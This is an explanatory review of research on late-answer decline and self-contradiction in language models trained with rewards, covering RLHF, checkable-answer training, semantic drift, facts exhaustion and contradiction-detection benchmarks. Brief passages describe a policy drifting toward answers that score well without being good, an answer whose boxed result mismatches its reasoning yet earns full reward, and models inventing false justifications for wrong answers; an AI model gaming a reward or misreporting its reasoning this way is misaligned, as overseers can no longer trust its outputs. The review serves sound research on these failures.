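# Late decline and self-contradiction in long answers from language models trained on rewards

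## How a model is trained on rewards, and what counts as contradicting itself

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Developers first fit the model to a very large amount of text, then train it further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is given a number called a reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Chat assistants trained this way often write longer answers than needed, and in a long answer a statement near the end sometimes clashes with one near the beginning. Whether the rewards cause these clashes depends on what the rewards measure and on what counts as a clash.

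### One token at a time

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

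In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the language model being trained.

An answer ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, a vocabulary entry that stands for no text. *Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by having every later position hold an empty padding token with probability one. An answer can also end by reaching a fixed maximum length, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *ESPO*, which describes a method for cutting failed answers short during training.

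An answer can thus end at any step. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that a single draw from the vocabulary plus the end token is equivalent to two draws, the first between stopping and continuing and the second, if the answer continues, for the next token. Small changes in the stopping probability can change the length of answers considerably. If the chance of stopping were 1 in 200 at every step, answers would average 200 tokens, and at 1 in 400 they would average 400. This is only an illustration, since real stopping probabilities vary widely from step to step and are close to zero in the middle of a sentence.

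Researchers do not yet understand how a model learns to favour the stop token at the right moment. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, points out that the training objective has no special term for this token and treats it like any other. Dräger trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence a set number of times and then stop. In one type of network, the internal state came to encode how much copying remained. Changing that state made the network stop one copy early, with the shortened output correct, in 94.4 percent of new sequences. The result applies only loosely to chat assistants, because most of them use transformers, a different design, and an open-ended answer has no set number of repetitions to count.

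Errors in this probability make outputs too short or too long. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites work on machine translation in which models gave short outputs too much probability and stopped early. It also cites the opposite failure in image-captioning models, which kept writing after they had covered everything relevant because they had been fine-tuned on long captions. Both failures can occur without training on rewards. Imitating long examples is enough to produce long answers, which is one reason to be careful about blaming reinforcement learning for them.

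### From human preferences to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of the two main kinds of reward training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a three-step procedure, which OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022.

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. It continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning mostly fixes this. Developers train the model on questions paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as before but counting only the tokens of the answer, including the one that ends it. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's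 book, a small base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

Next, people compare answers. A rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of such choices (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) become the data for a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the raters' choices:

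P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so a score means nothing on its own. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so if a rater rejected an answer because its last sentence contradicted its second, the data show only that the answer was rejected.

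Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards what scored well. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy under no restraint tends to drift towards answers that score well without being good. A larger β holds it closer to its starting point.

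In the standard design the score belongs to the finished answer, and software reads it off at the last token. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write out what each token then receives:

- every token before the last: −β × log(π / π_ref)
- the last token: the same term, plus r(x, y)

Before the last token, the only signal is the penalty, which measures departure from the starting model and not whether a sentence is true or consistent with the others. A score of 1.4 for a ten-sentence answer doesn't show which sentence lowered it. Working out which tokens are responsible for the score is the problem of credit assignment, and Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, attributes its difficulty in RLHF to this single late reward. Algorithms differ in how they use the score to adjust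 each token's probability, through a quantity called the advantage.

A model can still learn when credit assignment is difficult. If a reward model reliably gives lower scores to answers that contradict themselves, training over many thousands of samples will favour consistent answers, though slowly and with a good deal of noise. But if the reward model misses the contradictions, training has no penalty to learn from.

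### When a program can check the answer

Much of the recent evidence comes from another kind of reward training, used for tasks such as mathematics and programming. A program can check the results of these tasks, so there is no need to model human preferences. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; "RL with checkable answers" means the same thing.

In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The model adds them up and puts its answer, 77, in a marked box. A short script compares the boxed number with the known total and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the check is a set of tests that the program must pass. Training samples several responses to each problem, makes the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times.

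The reward is again one number at the end, and Li and colleagues write it as zero at every step before the last. It covers less than a preference score because the script checks only the box, while a rater sees the whole answer. A response could argue for 75, put 77 in the box and earn full marks, which would be a reasoning-answer mismatch. Lambert notes that many developers also drop the KL penalty in this kind of training, because the runs are long and the reward is harder to exploit. Dropping it removes even the weak token-by-token pull towards the starting model.

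Models trained this way usually write at length before they answer. Asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek's R1 model first wrote several paragraphs of notes on imagery and rhyme, set off by special markers, and then the poem. The notes are reasoning, which many products hide or collapse, and the poem is the delivered answer. Anyone measuring length or consistency has to specify which of the two they are measuring, because reasoning naturally contains false starts. Longer reasoning also tends to go with better results on hard problems, so an increase in its length doesn't show that the delivered answer has become too long.

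Models are often trained on both kinds of reward. The last stage of R1's training, for example, uses both checkable problems and preference-based reward models. A comparison between a released model and its base model therefore shows the combined effects of both kinds of reward and supervised fine-tuning.

### What counts as a self-contradiction

An answer contradicts itself when it makes two claims about the same thing under the same conditions, the claims cannot both be true, and neither has been withdrawn by the end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, use essentially this definition in a test of models that answer questions about images, and their grader must point to the two passages that clash. An invented answer about an invented railway shows how the definition works:

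> The Orley Valley line opened in 1884 to carry slate down to the harbour. It has nine stations today, all open year-round. Trains run every hour, and every half hour in summer. The hills above the third stop are good for walking. Passengers buy their tickets on board. All eleven stations on the line now have step-free access.

The second sentence gives the line nine stations, and the last gives it eleven. Both sentences describe the same line at the present day, and nothing in between corrects either figure. A reader can tell from the answer alone that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one.

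With small changes, the answer would no longer count as contradicting itself. "Correction: the line has eleven stations, not nine" would withdraw the earlier claim. "In 1910 the line had eleven stations" would change the conditions. If both sentences said eleven and the true figure were nine, the answer would be wrong but consistent. If the model said nine in one answer and eleven when asked again, or a few turns later in the same conversation, the disagreement would be between answers, which random sampling of tokens alone can cause. Wang and colleagues also exclude hedges, such as saying that a second date for an object cannot be ruled out.

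These boundaries are hard to apply. Wang and colleagues compared automatic graders with human annotators on 2,500 responses, using F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. The graders scored 90.2 to 95.3 percent at spotting reasoning that had leaked into the delivered answer, but only 56.1 to 62.5 percent at spotting contradictions. The researchers' rules also count wavering such as "no, let me look again" as leaked reasoning, not as contradiction. A measured contradiction rate therefore depends a good deal on who or what does the grading.

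### Three separate claims

The complaint about long answers bundles together three claims:

1. Reward training makes answers longer than is useful.
2. The later parts of long answers are worse than the earlier parts, in accuracy, relevance or consistency. "Late decline" is a convenient name for this.
3. Reward training makes a model contradict itself more.

Longer answers, late decline and self-contradiction could each occur without the other two. If training simply doubled the length of every sentence, the answer would be too long, but its end would be as good as its beginning and no two statements would contradict each other. Late decline could occur without being caused by rewards, if base models made errors in the same places when they wrote at the same length, and the late errors could be false statements that contradict nothing earlier. Training could also make contradictions more frequent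 without changing the length of answers, with both contradictory statements in the opening lines.

Lambert prints two answers from the Tülu 3 family of models to the question of what RLHF is, and they illustrate only the claim about length. The answer after supervised fine-tuning ran to four paragraphs. Preference training, by a method that fits the policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model, produced a longer answer that included thirteen list items but, in Lambert's judgment, gave similar information. A single pair is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the longer answer got worse towards its end.

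A longer answer does not necessarily have a worse ending. Cheng and colleagues compared how unpredictable the wording was, per token, in longer and shorter outputs to the same prompt. In base models, the longer outputs were often more predictable, which suggests redundancy. In fine-tuned models, the relation mostly shifted toward longer outputs being less predictable. Fine-tuning here includes imitation as well as training on rewards. The finding is evidence that longer answers need not be repetitive, but it does not show whether they are accurate, because unpredictable text can still be false.

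Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that excess length can increase without a comparable increase in contradiction. They trained two versions of the model Qwen3-VL with a reward for correctness alone. Their closest measure of excess length, the share of responses with needless repetition, rose from 33.0 to 43.8 percent in the smaller version and from 25.3 to 36.3 percent in the larger. Contradiction barely changed, going from 13.0 to 13.8 percent in the smaller version and from 9.7 to 9.9 percent in the larger. However, they chose the prompts to provoke failures, and a grader that is weak on contradictions could miss a modest rise.

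An answer with more statements has more chances to contradict itself, because any two statements can clash. Six statements form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66. If training doubled the number of statements in an answer and each pair kept the same small chance of clashing, the expected number of clashing pairs would rise more than fourfold, even though the model was no less consistent per pair. The share of answers that contain a contradiction is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has become less consistent or is only making more statements.

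## Measurements of accuracy from the start of an answer to its end

Researchers can look for late decline in a model's finished answers without changing its training. They split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The sentence "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" yields at least three, which give his nationality, profession and date of birth. Researchers then check each fact against a source and compare factual precision, the share of facts that the source supports, at different points in the answer. If precision falls from the first facts to the last, the answer has declined, whether or not rewards caused the fall.

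### Correct facts first, wrong facts later

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, devised a score for this pattern, which they call semantic drift. They had Llama 2 70B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker gave each atomic fact a label, 1 if Wikipedia supported it and 0 if not. For a biography with N facts, the score tries every place k at which the list could be cut in two:

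SD = maximum over k of ½ × [ (supported facts among the first k) / k + (unsupported facts among the other N − k) / (N − k) ]

The drift point is the cut that gives the highest value. A biography scores 1 if all its correct facts come before all its wrong ones.

Suppose six facts are labelled 1 1 1 0 0 1, where 1 means supported and 0 means unsupported. A cut after the third fact leaves 3 of 3 supported on the left and 2 of 3 unsupported on the right. These average to 0.83, which is the score because every other cut gives less. In the reverse order, 1 0 0 1 1 1, the errors come early and the text improves, but a cut after the first fact gives 1 of 1 and 2 of 5, so the score is still 0.70. A text can score high without much of a decline because the formula always uses the cut with the highest average.

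That matters for the main result, an average score of 0.78. Only 44.56 percent of the facts in these biographies were supported. If the first fact of a biography is right, as an opening such as "she is a singer" usually is, and the rest are right 44 percent of the time in no particular order, a cut after the first fact also gives a score of (1 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.78.

Two checks by Spataru and colleagues deal with much of this problem. When they required at least three facts on each side of the cut, 44.89 percent of the biographies still scored above 0.75. They also ran a permutation test on the high-scoring biographies, shuffling the labels of each one 1,000 times and counting how often a shuffled version scored as high as the real one. If the order of the facts didn't matter, this would happen often. The main text puts the average probability below 0.02 and the appendix puts it below 0.02 percent,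 which is a hundred times smaller, but both are small. The order is therefore very unlikely to be an accident in at least two-fifths of the biographies, a more modest finding than an average of 0.78 suggests.

The drift also began early, within the first tenth of the facts in 37 percent of the biographies. Fewer than 7 percent contained ten correct facts before the first wrong one. The model was weak by current standards, and it seems to have had little information about many of the people beyond their occupation.

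Meta's chat version of the same model, trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, scored 77.06 out of 100, against 78.07 for the base model. The base model had no reward training, so semantic drift does not require RLHF. It is harder to tell from these two scores whether RLHF changes the amount of drift. The base model continued the words "This is a Wikipedia article about", while the chat model answered the request "Tell me a bio of". The chat model also stated more facts per biography (50.55 against 43.89), and a slightly smaller share of them were right (41.72 percent). In addition, the score barely differs between models with very different accuracy, so it could easily fail to show an effect of RLHF. Falcon 7B, with 24.64 percent of its facts supported, scored 76.81, and GPT-4, with 53.54 percent, scored 78.12.

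If the correct facts come first, stopping sooner should raise precision. Spataru and colleagues tried several stopping rules on the base model:

| When the text stops | Facts per biography | Facts supported | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the length limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | all |
| At the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| When the end-of-sequence token is among the 5 likeliest | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
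| When the end-of-sequence token is among the 10 likeliest | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| When sentences agree less with other samples | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |

Stopping at the drift point requires already knowing which facts are right, so its result is an upper limit for the other methods. The rule in the last row doesn't require that knowledge. The model writes several biographies of the same person, and the text stops when its sentences become much less similar to those in the other versions, on the assumption that invented details will differ between versions.

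Every stopping rule discards many correct facts. Stopping at the drift point removes 92 percent of the wrong facts but also 58 percent of the correct ones, so the late text is less accurate than the early text but still contains useful information. The rules based on the end-of-sequence token are the most relevant to reward training. Ending the text when that token ranked among the five most likely next tokens raised precision by 13 points without changing what the model knew. Training that made the token less likely could lower precision by leaving more text after the drift point.

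### Summaries of a document

A model summarizing a document has everything it needs in the prompt, so it can't run out of knowledge as it can when writing a biography from memory. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured accuracy by position in such summaries. The sources ran from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the longer summaries could be up to 30 percent as long as their source. A second model estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly some sentence of the source supported each atomic fact in the summary. They then cut each summary into fifths and averaged the estimates within each fifth. Their measure of late decline is the average for the first four fifths minus the average for the last fifth, in points out of 100.

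| Model and length of source | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 7,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

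The last fifth of Llama's answers was the least accurate, or tied for least accurate, at every source length, and the model's accuracy also declined late in its answers on scientific papers and government reports. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar pattern. Late decline is common, but Mistral, a model of ordinary design, largely avoided it. Its answers were often least accurate at the beginning, and at several source lengths the last fifth was as accurate as the rest or more so.

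Yang and colleagues tested whether the decline occurs because all summaries put the main points first and the less certain details last. They scored human-written summaries of news articles about 2,000 tokens long. Scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part. The comparison covers one model and one collection of articles, but it suggests that the form of a summary does not fully explain the decline.

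Yang and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a transformer's next one. In Llama, the attention weight for the last sentence of the summary was nearly four times that for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, all three were similar. They interpret this as Llama relying more and more on its own text and less on the document. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across two models that differ in many other respects, and they did not alter the attention to test whether accuracy changed.

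A test of remedies gives some indirect support to the idea that writing continuously at length contributes to the late decline. With 7,000-token sources, Llama's late decline was 10.3 points. It fell to 2.0 points when a procedure split the source into chunks, had the model summarise each one and merged the results.

The same trial includes a rare comparison with a model that had extra preference training, LongWriter. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long outputs, then trained it on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). LongWriter's late decline was 6.5 points, compared with 10.3 for ordinary Llama. This is some evidence against the idea that preference training always makes endings worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because the fine-tuning on long outputs could account for the difference and ordinary Llama was itself instruction-trained.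 None of the four models in the main experiment was a base model.

### Three possible causes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to find out why longer answers are less accurate. They asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Factual precision was 94.5 percent at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent between the shortest and the longest answers.

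These figures give the accuracy of whole answers, not of positions within them. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography were as accurate as a 100-word biography, and the facts were evenly spread, the other 400 words would have a precision of about 89.5 percent, five points lower than the first 100. That decline is much smaller than the steep drop in the Llama 2 biographies.

The decline is also small compared with the error of the automatic checker, which looked for support for each fact on a Wikipedia page and, if it found none, through a Google search. In a test on 786 facts, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.31 percent of the time. Random errors would cancel out in a comparison of lengths, but longer biographies contain more obscure details, and a search is more likely to miss evidence for a true detail if it is obscure. Part of the decline could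 therefore come from the checker's errors.

Zhao and colleagues propose three possible causes. Early errors might lead to later ones (error propagation), the growing text might make it harder for the model to stay accurate (long context), or the model might use its most reliable knowledge first and then fall back on less certain details, which they call facts exhaustion. They designed a separate experiment for each cause.

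**Error propagation.** They first treated each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported fact, and computed its autocorrelation, which measures how far a value predicts the value k places later:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value at place t and x̄ is the average of the series. The result was weak for neighbouring facts, at about 0.1, and close to zero for facts further apart. Errors had a slight tendency to come in pairs but did not accumulate over a biography. This pairing may not matter much, since neighbouring atomic facts often come from the same sentence.

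Next they planted an error. They took the first sentence of a biography, falsified it, and had the model write the rest. Harrison Ford's birthday, for example, became July 14, 1943. The precision of each part, in percent, was as follows:

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08 | 92.01 | 90.79 |
| Falsified | 82.95 | 91.50 | 91.17 |

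The second sentence was half a point worse, but the remaining text as a whole was slightly better. The gain may come from the model including fewer facts after the first sentence, an average of 58.6 compared with 60.4. Since the experimenters inserted the error themselves, this is stronger evidence about cause than the autocorrelation. But the kind of error limits how widely the result applies, because few later facts in a life story depend on the exact day someone was born.

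**Long context.** To test whether a long preceding text is harmful in itself, Zhao and colleagues had the model write two sections about a person. The first covered early life or personal life in about 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in 200 words, and they scored only this section. Its precision barely changed as the first section grew, which suggests that the length of the preceding text did no harm. Precision went from 92.50 percent after 100 words on early life to 92.26 percent after about 400, and from 92.49 percent after about 150 words on personal life to 92.79 percent after 450. The test covers only a few hundred words, so it is weak evidence about answers of several thousand.

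**Facts exhaustion.** The last experiment kept the total at 800 words, half on each of two topics, and varied how deeply each answer had to go into a topic. In one condition, the model wrote one 400-word answer about a person's early life and another about their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on the career, in both orders. Precision was 86.02 percent when each answer covered one topic and 88.27 percent when each covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.49 and 85.35 percent. Across all pairs of topics, covering both in each answer raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points.

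All of these percentages are lower than the 90.5 percent for a general 500-word biography, as one would expect if the model runs out of facts sooner on a narrow topic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause. Their evidence fits this conclusion well, but they tested only GPT-4o and could not inspect what it knew, so they inferred the exhaustion from what it wrote.

Models that describe images behave similarly. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that these models mentioned more non-existent objects towards the end of a description. The researchers then left the models less to describe, either by cropping the image to about a third of its area or by putting two sentences of description in the prompt and asking for other details. Both changes made the non-existent objects appear earlier in the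 response, and adding more description to the prompt moved them earlier still. This suggests that position alone does not cause the errors.

Because of facts exhaustion, reward training could cause late decline just by making answers longer. If a model wrote 500 words on a subject where it used to write 100, it would have to use less certain knowledge. Its precision would then fall even if training had damaged neither its knowledge nor its ability to keep track of a long text. The same increase in length would do less harm if the extra words covered new topics.

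### Facts on request, and early mistakes that spread

Other studies do find large effects of position, and of earlier errors. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters five factual questions about one subject in a single request, and also asked each question separately. They did this for 600 subjects, half popular and half obscure. In the long answers, accuracy dropped steadily from 51.3 percent for the first requested fact to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Nearly all the models were also more accurate when they answered the questions one by one. A simple lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain some of the errors in the long answers, because the model could supply those facts when asked directly.

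The fall of 21 points is much steeper than any in the GPT-4o experiments, which could be because the tasks differ. GPT-4o could leave facts it had not learned out of a biography, but here the request specified all five facts. The models here were smaller too, so they had less knowledge to draw on. The order of the questions could also have contributed. Another language model wrote them from a Wikipedia article, and the main analysis did not shuffle them. If that model tended to put basic facts first and finer points later, the fifth question would be harder than the first regardless of its position. Shuffling the questions would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

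Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report momentum in accuracy. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent. After three errors in a row, accuracy fell to 24 percent, from 45 percent. They take this as a sign that errors lead to further errors. But such runs also appear when some subjects are easier than others. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the facts right on half of the subjects and 20 percent on the other half, with every fact independent of the one before. Four correct facts in a row would make it very likely that the subject is an easy one, so the next fact would be correct about 60 percent of the time. After three errors, the figure would be 24 percent. These numbers are close to the observed ones, even though errors in this example have no effect on later facts.

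An older study gives better evidence that an early error can cause later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps. Some asked whether a number is prime, some whether a senator from a given state had attended a given college, and some whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" (GPT-4 95.67 percent of the time and ChatGPT 98.40 percent), so they gave an answer before working through any of the steps. That answer was often wrong, and the models then supported it with a false explanation. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745.

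Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of the explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The conference version of the study, published a year later (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), added the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which rejected 94 percent. The models mostly had the knowledge to avoid the later error, but made it because it fitted what they had already written. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing.

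This does not really conflict with the falsified birthdays, because nothing later in a biography has to justify a false date of birth at the top. If a model wrongly answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime, it has to support that answer with a factor, and no true factor exists. An early error seems to spread when the rest of the answer has to justify it. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers, leaving no errors on the senators, at most 10 percent on the primes and at most 30 percent on the flights. About 95 percent of the remaining errors still came with a snowballed claim. The models Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2023, and current ones usually reason before they answer, so the immediate "Yes" or "No" is probably a smaller problem now.

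It also matters whether the model has a source document. A lack of well-known facts can hardly be the whole reason a summary gets worse, because the document supplies the facts, although a model that must fill a set length could still run out of important things to report. A more plausible cause is that the model relies less on the document as the summary goes on. The experiment with two-part biographies did not test this, because GPT-4o wrote them from memory. The term "late decline" may well cover several faults with different causes.

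### Which tokens training changes

A different kind of measurement compares a model before and after training, token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model answer 1,000 requests. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's text up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and warnings. Names, dates and other content mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

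The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. By the end, the base model sometimes gave the chat model's token a probability close to one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat and base models on answers to harmful requests and also found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens.

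This pattern may have sources other than reward training. Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifted tokens, and similar words among them, in two models that had received supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. *Nudging* (2024) offers a more general explanation, which is that chat and base models disagree mainly where the base model is uncertain. The base model gave no token a probability above one half at only 11 percent of positions, but these included more than 80 percent of the places where training had clearly changed the choice of token. An answer can open in many ways, while its later words depend heavily on the earlier ones, so the apparent effect of position may partly be an effect of uncertainty.

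Later work extends the comparison to RL with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined two such models on competition mathematics and found that the difference from the base model was again greatest near the beginning of a response. The difference fell through the middle and rose modestly towards the end, where training had adjusted the formatting and how the response stops. Individual responses varied widely around this average. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's ranking method to models trained on reasoning problems and found that the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO changed the base model's choices much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

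The changes are often concentrated in the early tokens of an answer, but not always. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared a reasoning model with a smaller instruction-trained one and found many of the disagreements at the beginnings of sentences, mostly in stylistic words connected with thinking. Part of that gap must come from the difference in size. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety. With this method, the difference from the base model stayed high at every position on safety questions and low on general ones.

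If training barely changes how the model chooses most late tokens, some late errors probably come from the base model. This agrees with the finding that base Llama 2 drifts about as much as its chat version. Training could still affect the end of an answer by changing its opening. An opening such as "Here are ten reasons" is a small change of style, but a base model that continues from those words will tend to list ten reasons, even if it can't produce ten good ones.

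The method has two limitations. At each position, the base model is given the text that the chat model has already written, so close agreement late in an answer shows only how the base model would continue that text. If the base model had written the answer from the start, it might have produced something quite different or stopped much earlier. An average over positions can also hide a change in the stopping probability, which matters at only a few places, such as the end of a paragraph.

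### Late errors that contradict nothing

The accuracy studies check facts one at a time against Wikipedia, a search engine, a reference answer or the document being summarised, but don't compare the statements in an answer with one another. In one example from Spataru and colleagues, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea says she was born in 1990 and later says 1989. The checker marks the second date as false. It also marks as false a statement in another text that calls one of her mixtapes an album, although this contradicts nothing else in that text. The errors behind a fall in precision could therefore be largely self-contradictions or include none.

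Accuracy and consistency can even conflict. A snowballed explanation is false because it agrees with the wrong answer before it. In the experiment with falsified birthdays, by contrast, GPT-4o could begin with the false date for Harrison Ford and later give his correct age in some year. The checker would count the age as supported, although it contradicts the opening sentence. The steady precision in that experiment is good evidence that the planted error did not spread, but it does not show how many of the biographies contradicted themselves. Measuring that requires searching for pairs of contradictory statements, as in *Lost in Stories* (2026), which found that contradictions in long generated stories tended to appear well after the facts they contradicted.

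Even fewer studies compare accuracy before and after reward training. Lin and colleagues compared models before and after training, but measured token choice rather than accuracy. Spataru and colleagues measured accuracy in a base model and its chat version, but used different prompts and numbers of facts for the two. A cleaner comparison would use answers of equal length, because answers often get longer during training, and would start from the fine-tuned model just before reward training begins.

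## Counts of contradictions within single long texts

To count the contradictions within a text, researchers usually have a person or a language model split it into claims, pair claims about the same thing, and judge whether both claims in each pair could be true together. The person or model then quotes the two passages behind each contradiction so that someone else can check the judgment.

Finding which claims to compare is the hardest step, because a text contains far more pairs of claims than claims, and a reader who never connects two passages will miss the contradiction between them. *CLASH* (2026), which describes a method for comparing policy documents, therefore separates the search for candidate pairs from the judgment of each pair. Much of the earlier work assumed that the right pair was already known.

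### Two sentences for the same place

In an early study, *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) tested four instruction-trained models. They had a model write a text, then went back to individual sentences and had the model write a second sentence for the same place. For ChatGPT, the second sentence contradicted the original in 17.7 percent of cases.

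A reader of the finished text sees only the first version. If that version gave the Orley Valley line nine stations and the second gave it eleven, the sentence would count as contradicted even if the text mentioned the number only once. The 17.7 percent is therefore how often two attempts disagree, which is useful for finding invented details because at least one of two conflicting versions must be false.

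The rate at which a model contradicts itself when it writes the same sentence twice is a poor guide to contradictions within one answer. A text could have a high rate and no internal contradictions. It could also give the number of stations as nine at the start and eleven at the end, yet have a rate of zero because the model wrote each sentence the same way both times. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different places in a text to future work.

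### Contradictions planted in existing documents

Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, tested whether language models can find two passages that contradict each other in one document. They took news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of 100 to 2,200 tokens and had GPT-4 pick out statements and write contradictory versions of them. Software then put one contradictory version into each document, either in place of the original statement or in addition to it, and kept the result only if the text still read smoothly. Human annotators confirmed that the contradictions were real. The final collection has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without.

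The share of contradictions GPT-4 detected depended heavily on the prompt. When it had to answer only yes or no, it recognised 8 percent of the contradictory documents. When it also had to quote its evidence, it found the planted sentence in 35.6 percent. When it was told that the document contained a contradiction and was allowed five guesses, the figure rose to 70.2 percent.

The annotators also classed the contradictions by distance. With five guesses, the models found the planted sentence in the following shares of documents:

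| Distance between the clashing passages | Documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one sentence | 73 | 37.0% | 50.7% |
| Up to four sentences apart | 220 | 38.6% | 63.2% |
| More than four sentences apart | 155 | 51.0% | 89.0% |

Li, Raheja and Kumar had expected the opposite. They suggest that the kind of contradiction matters more than the distance. GPT-4 found 87.7 percent of contradictions between numbers but only 50 percent of those between emotions, and some kinds are more common at certain distances. The length of the document made little difference either. GPT-4 found 64.0 percent of the contradictions in the shortest documents and 68.1 percent in the longest, so *CLASH* goes beyond these results when it says that models often miss contradictions in longer texts. But the longest documents have only 2,200 tokens, so the test provides little information about texts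 of many thousands of tokens.

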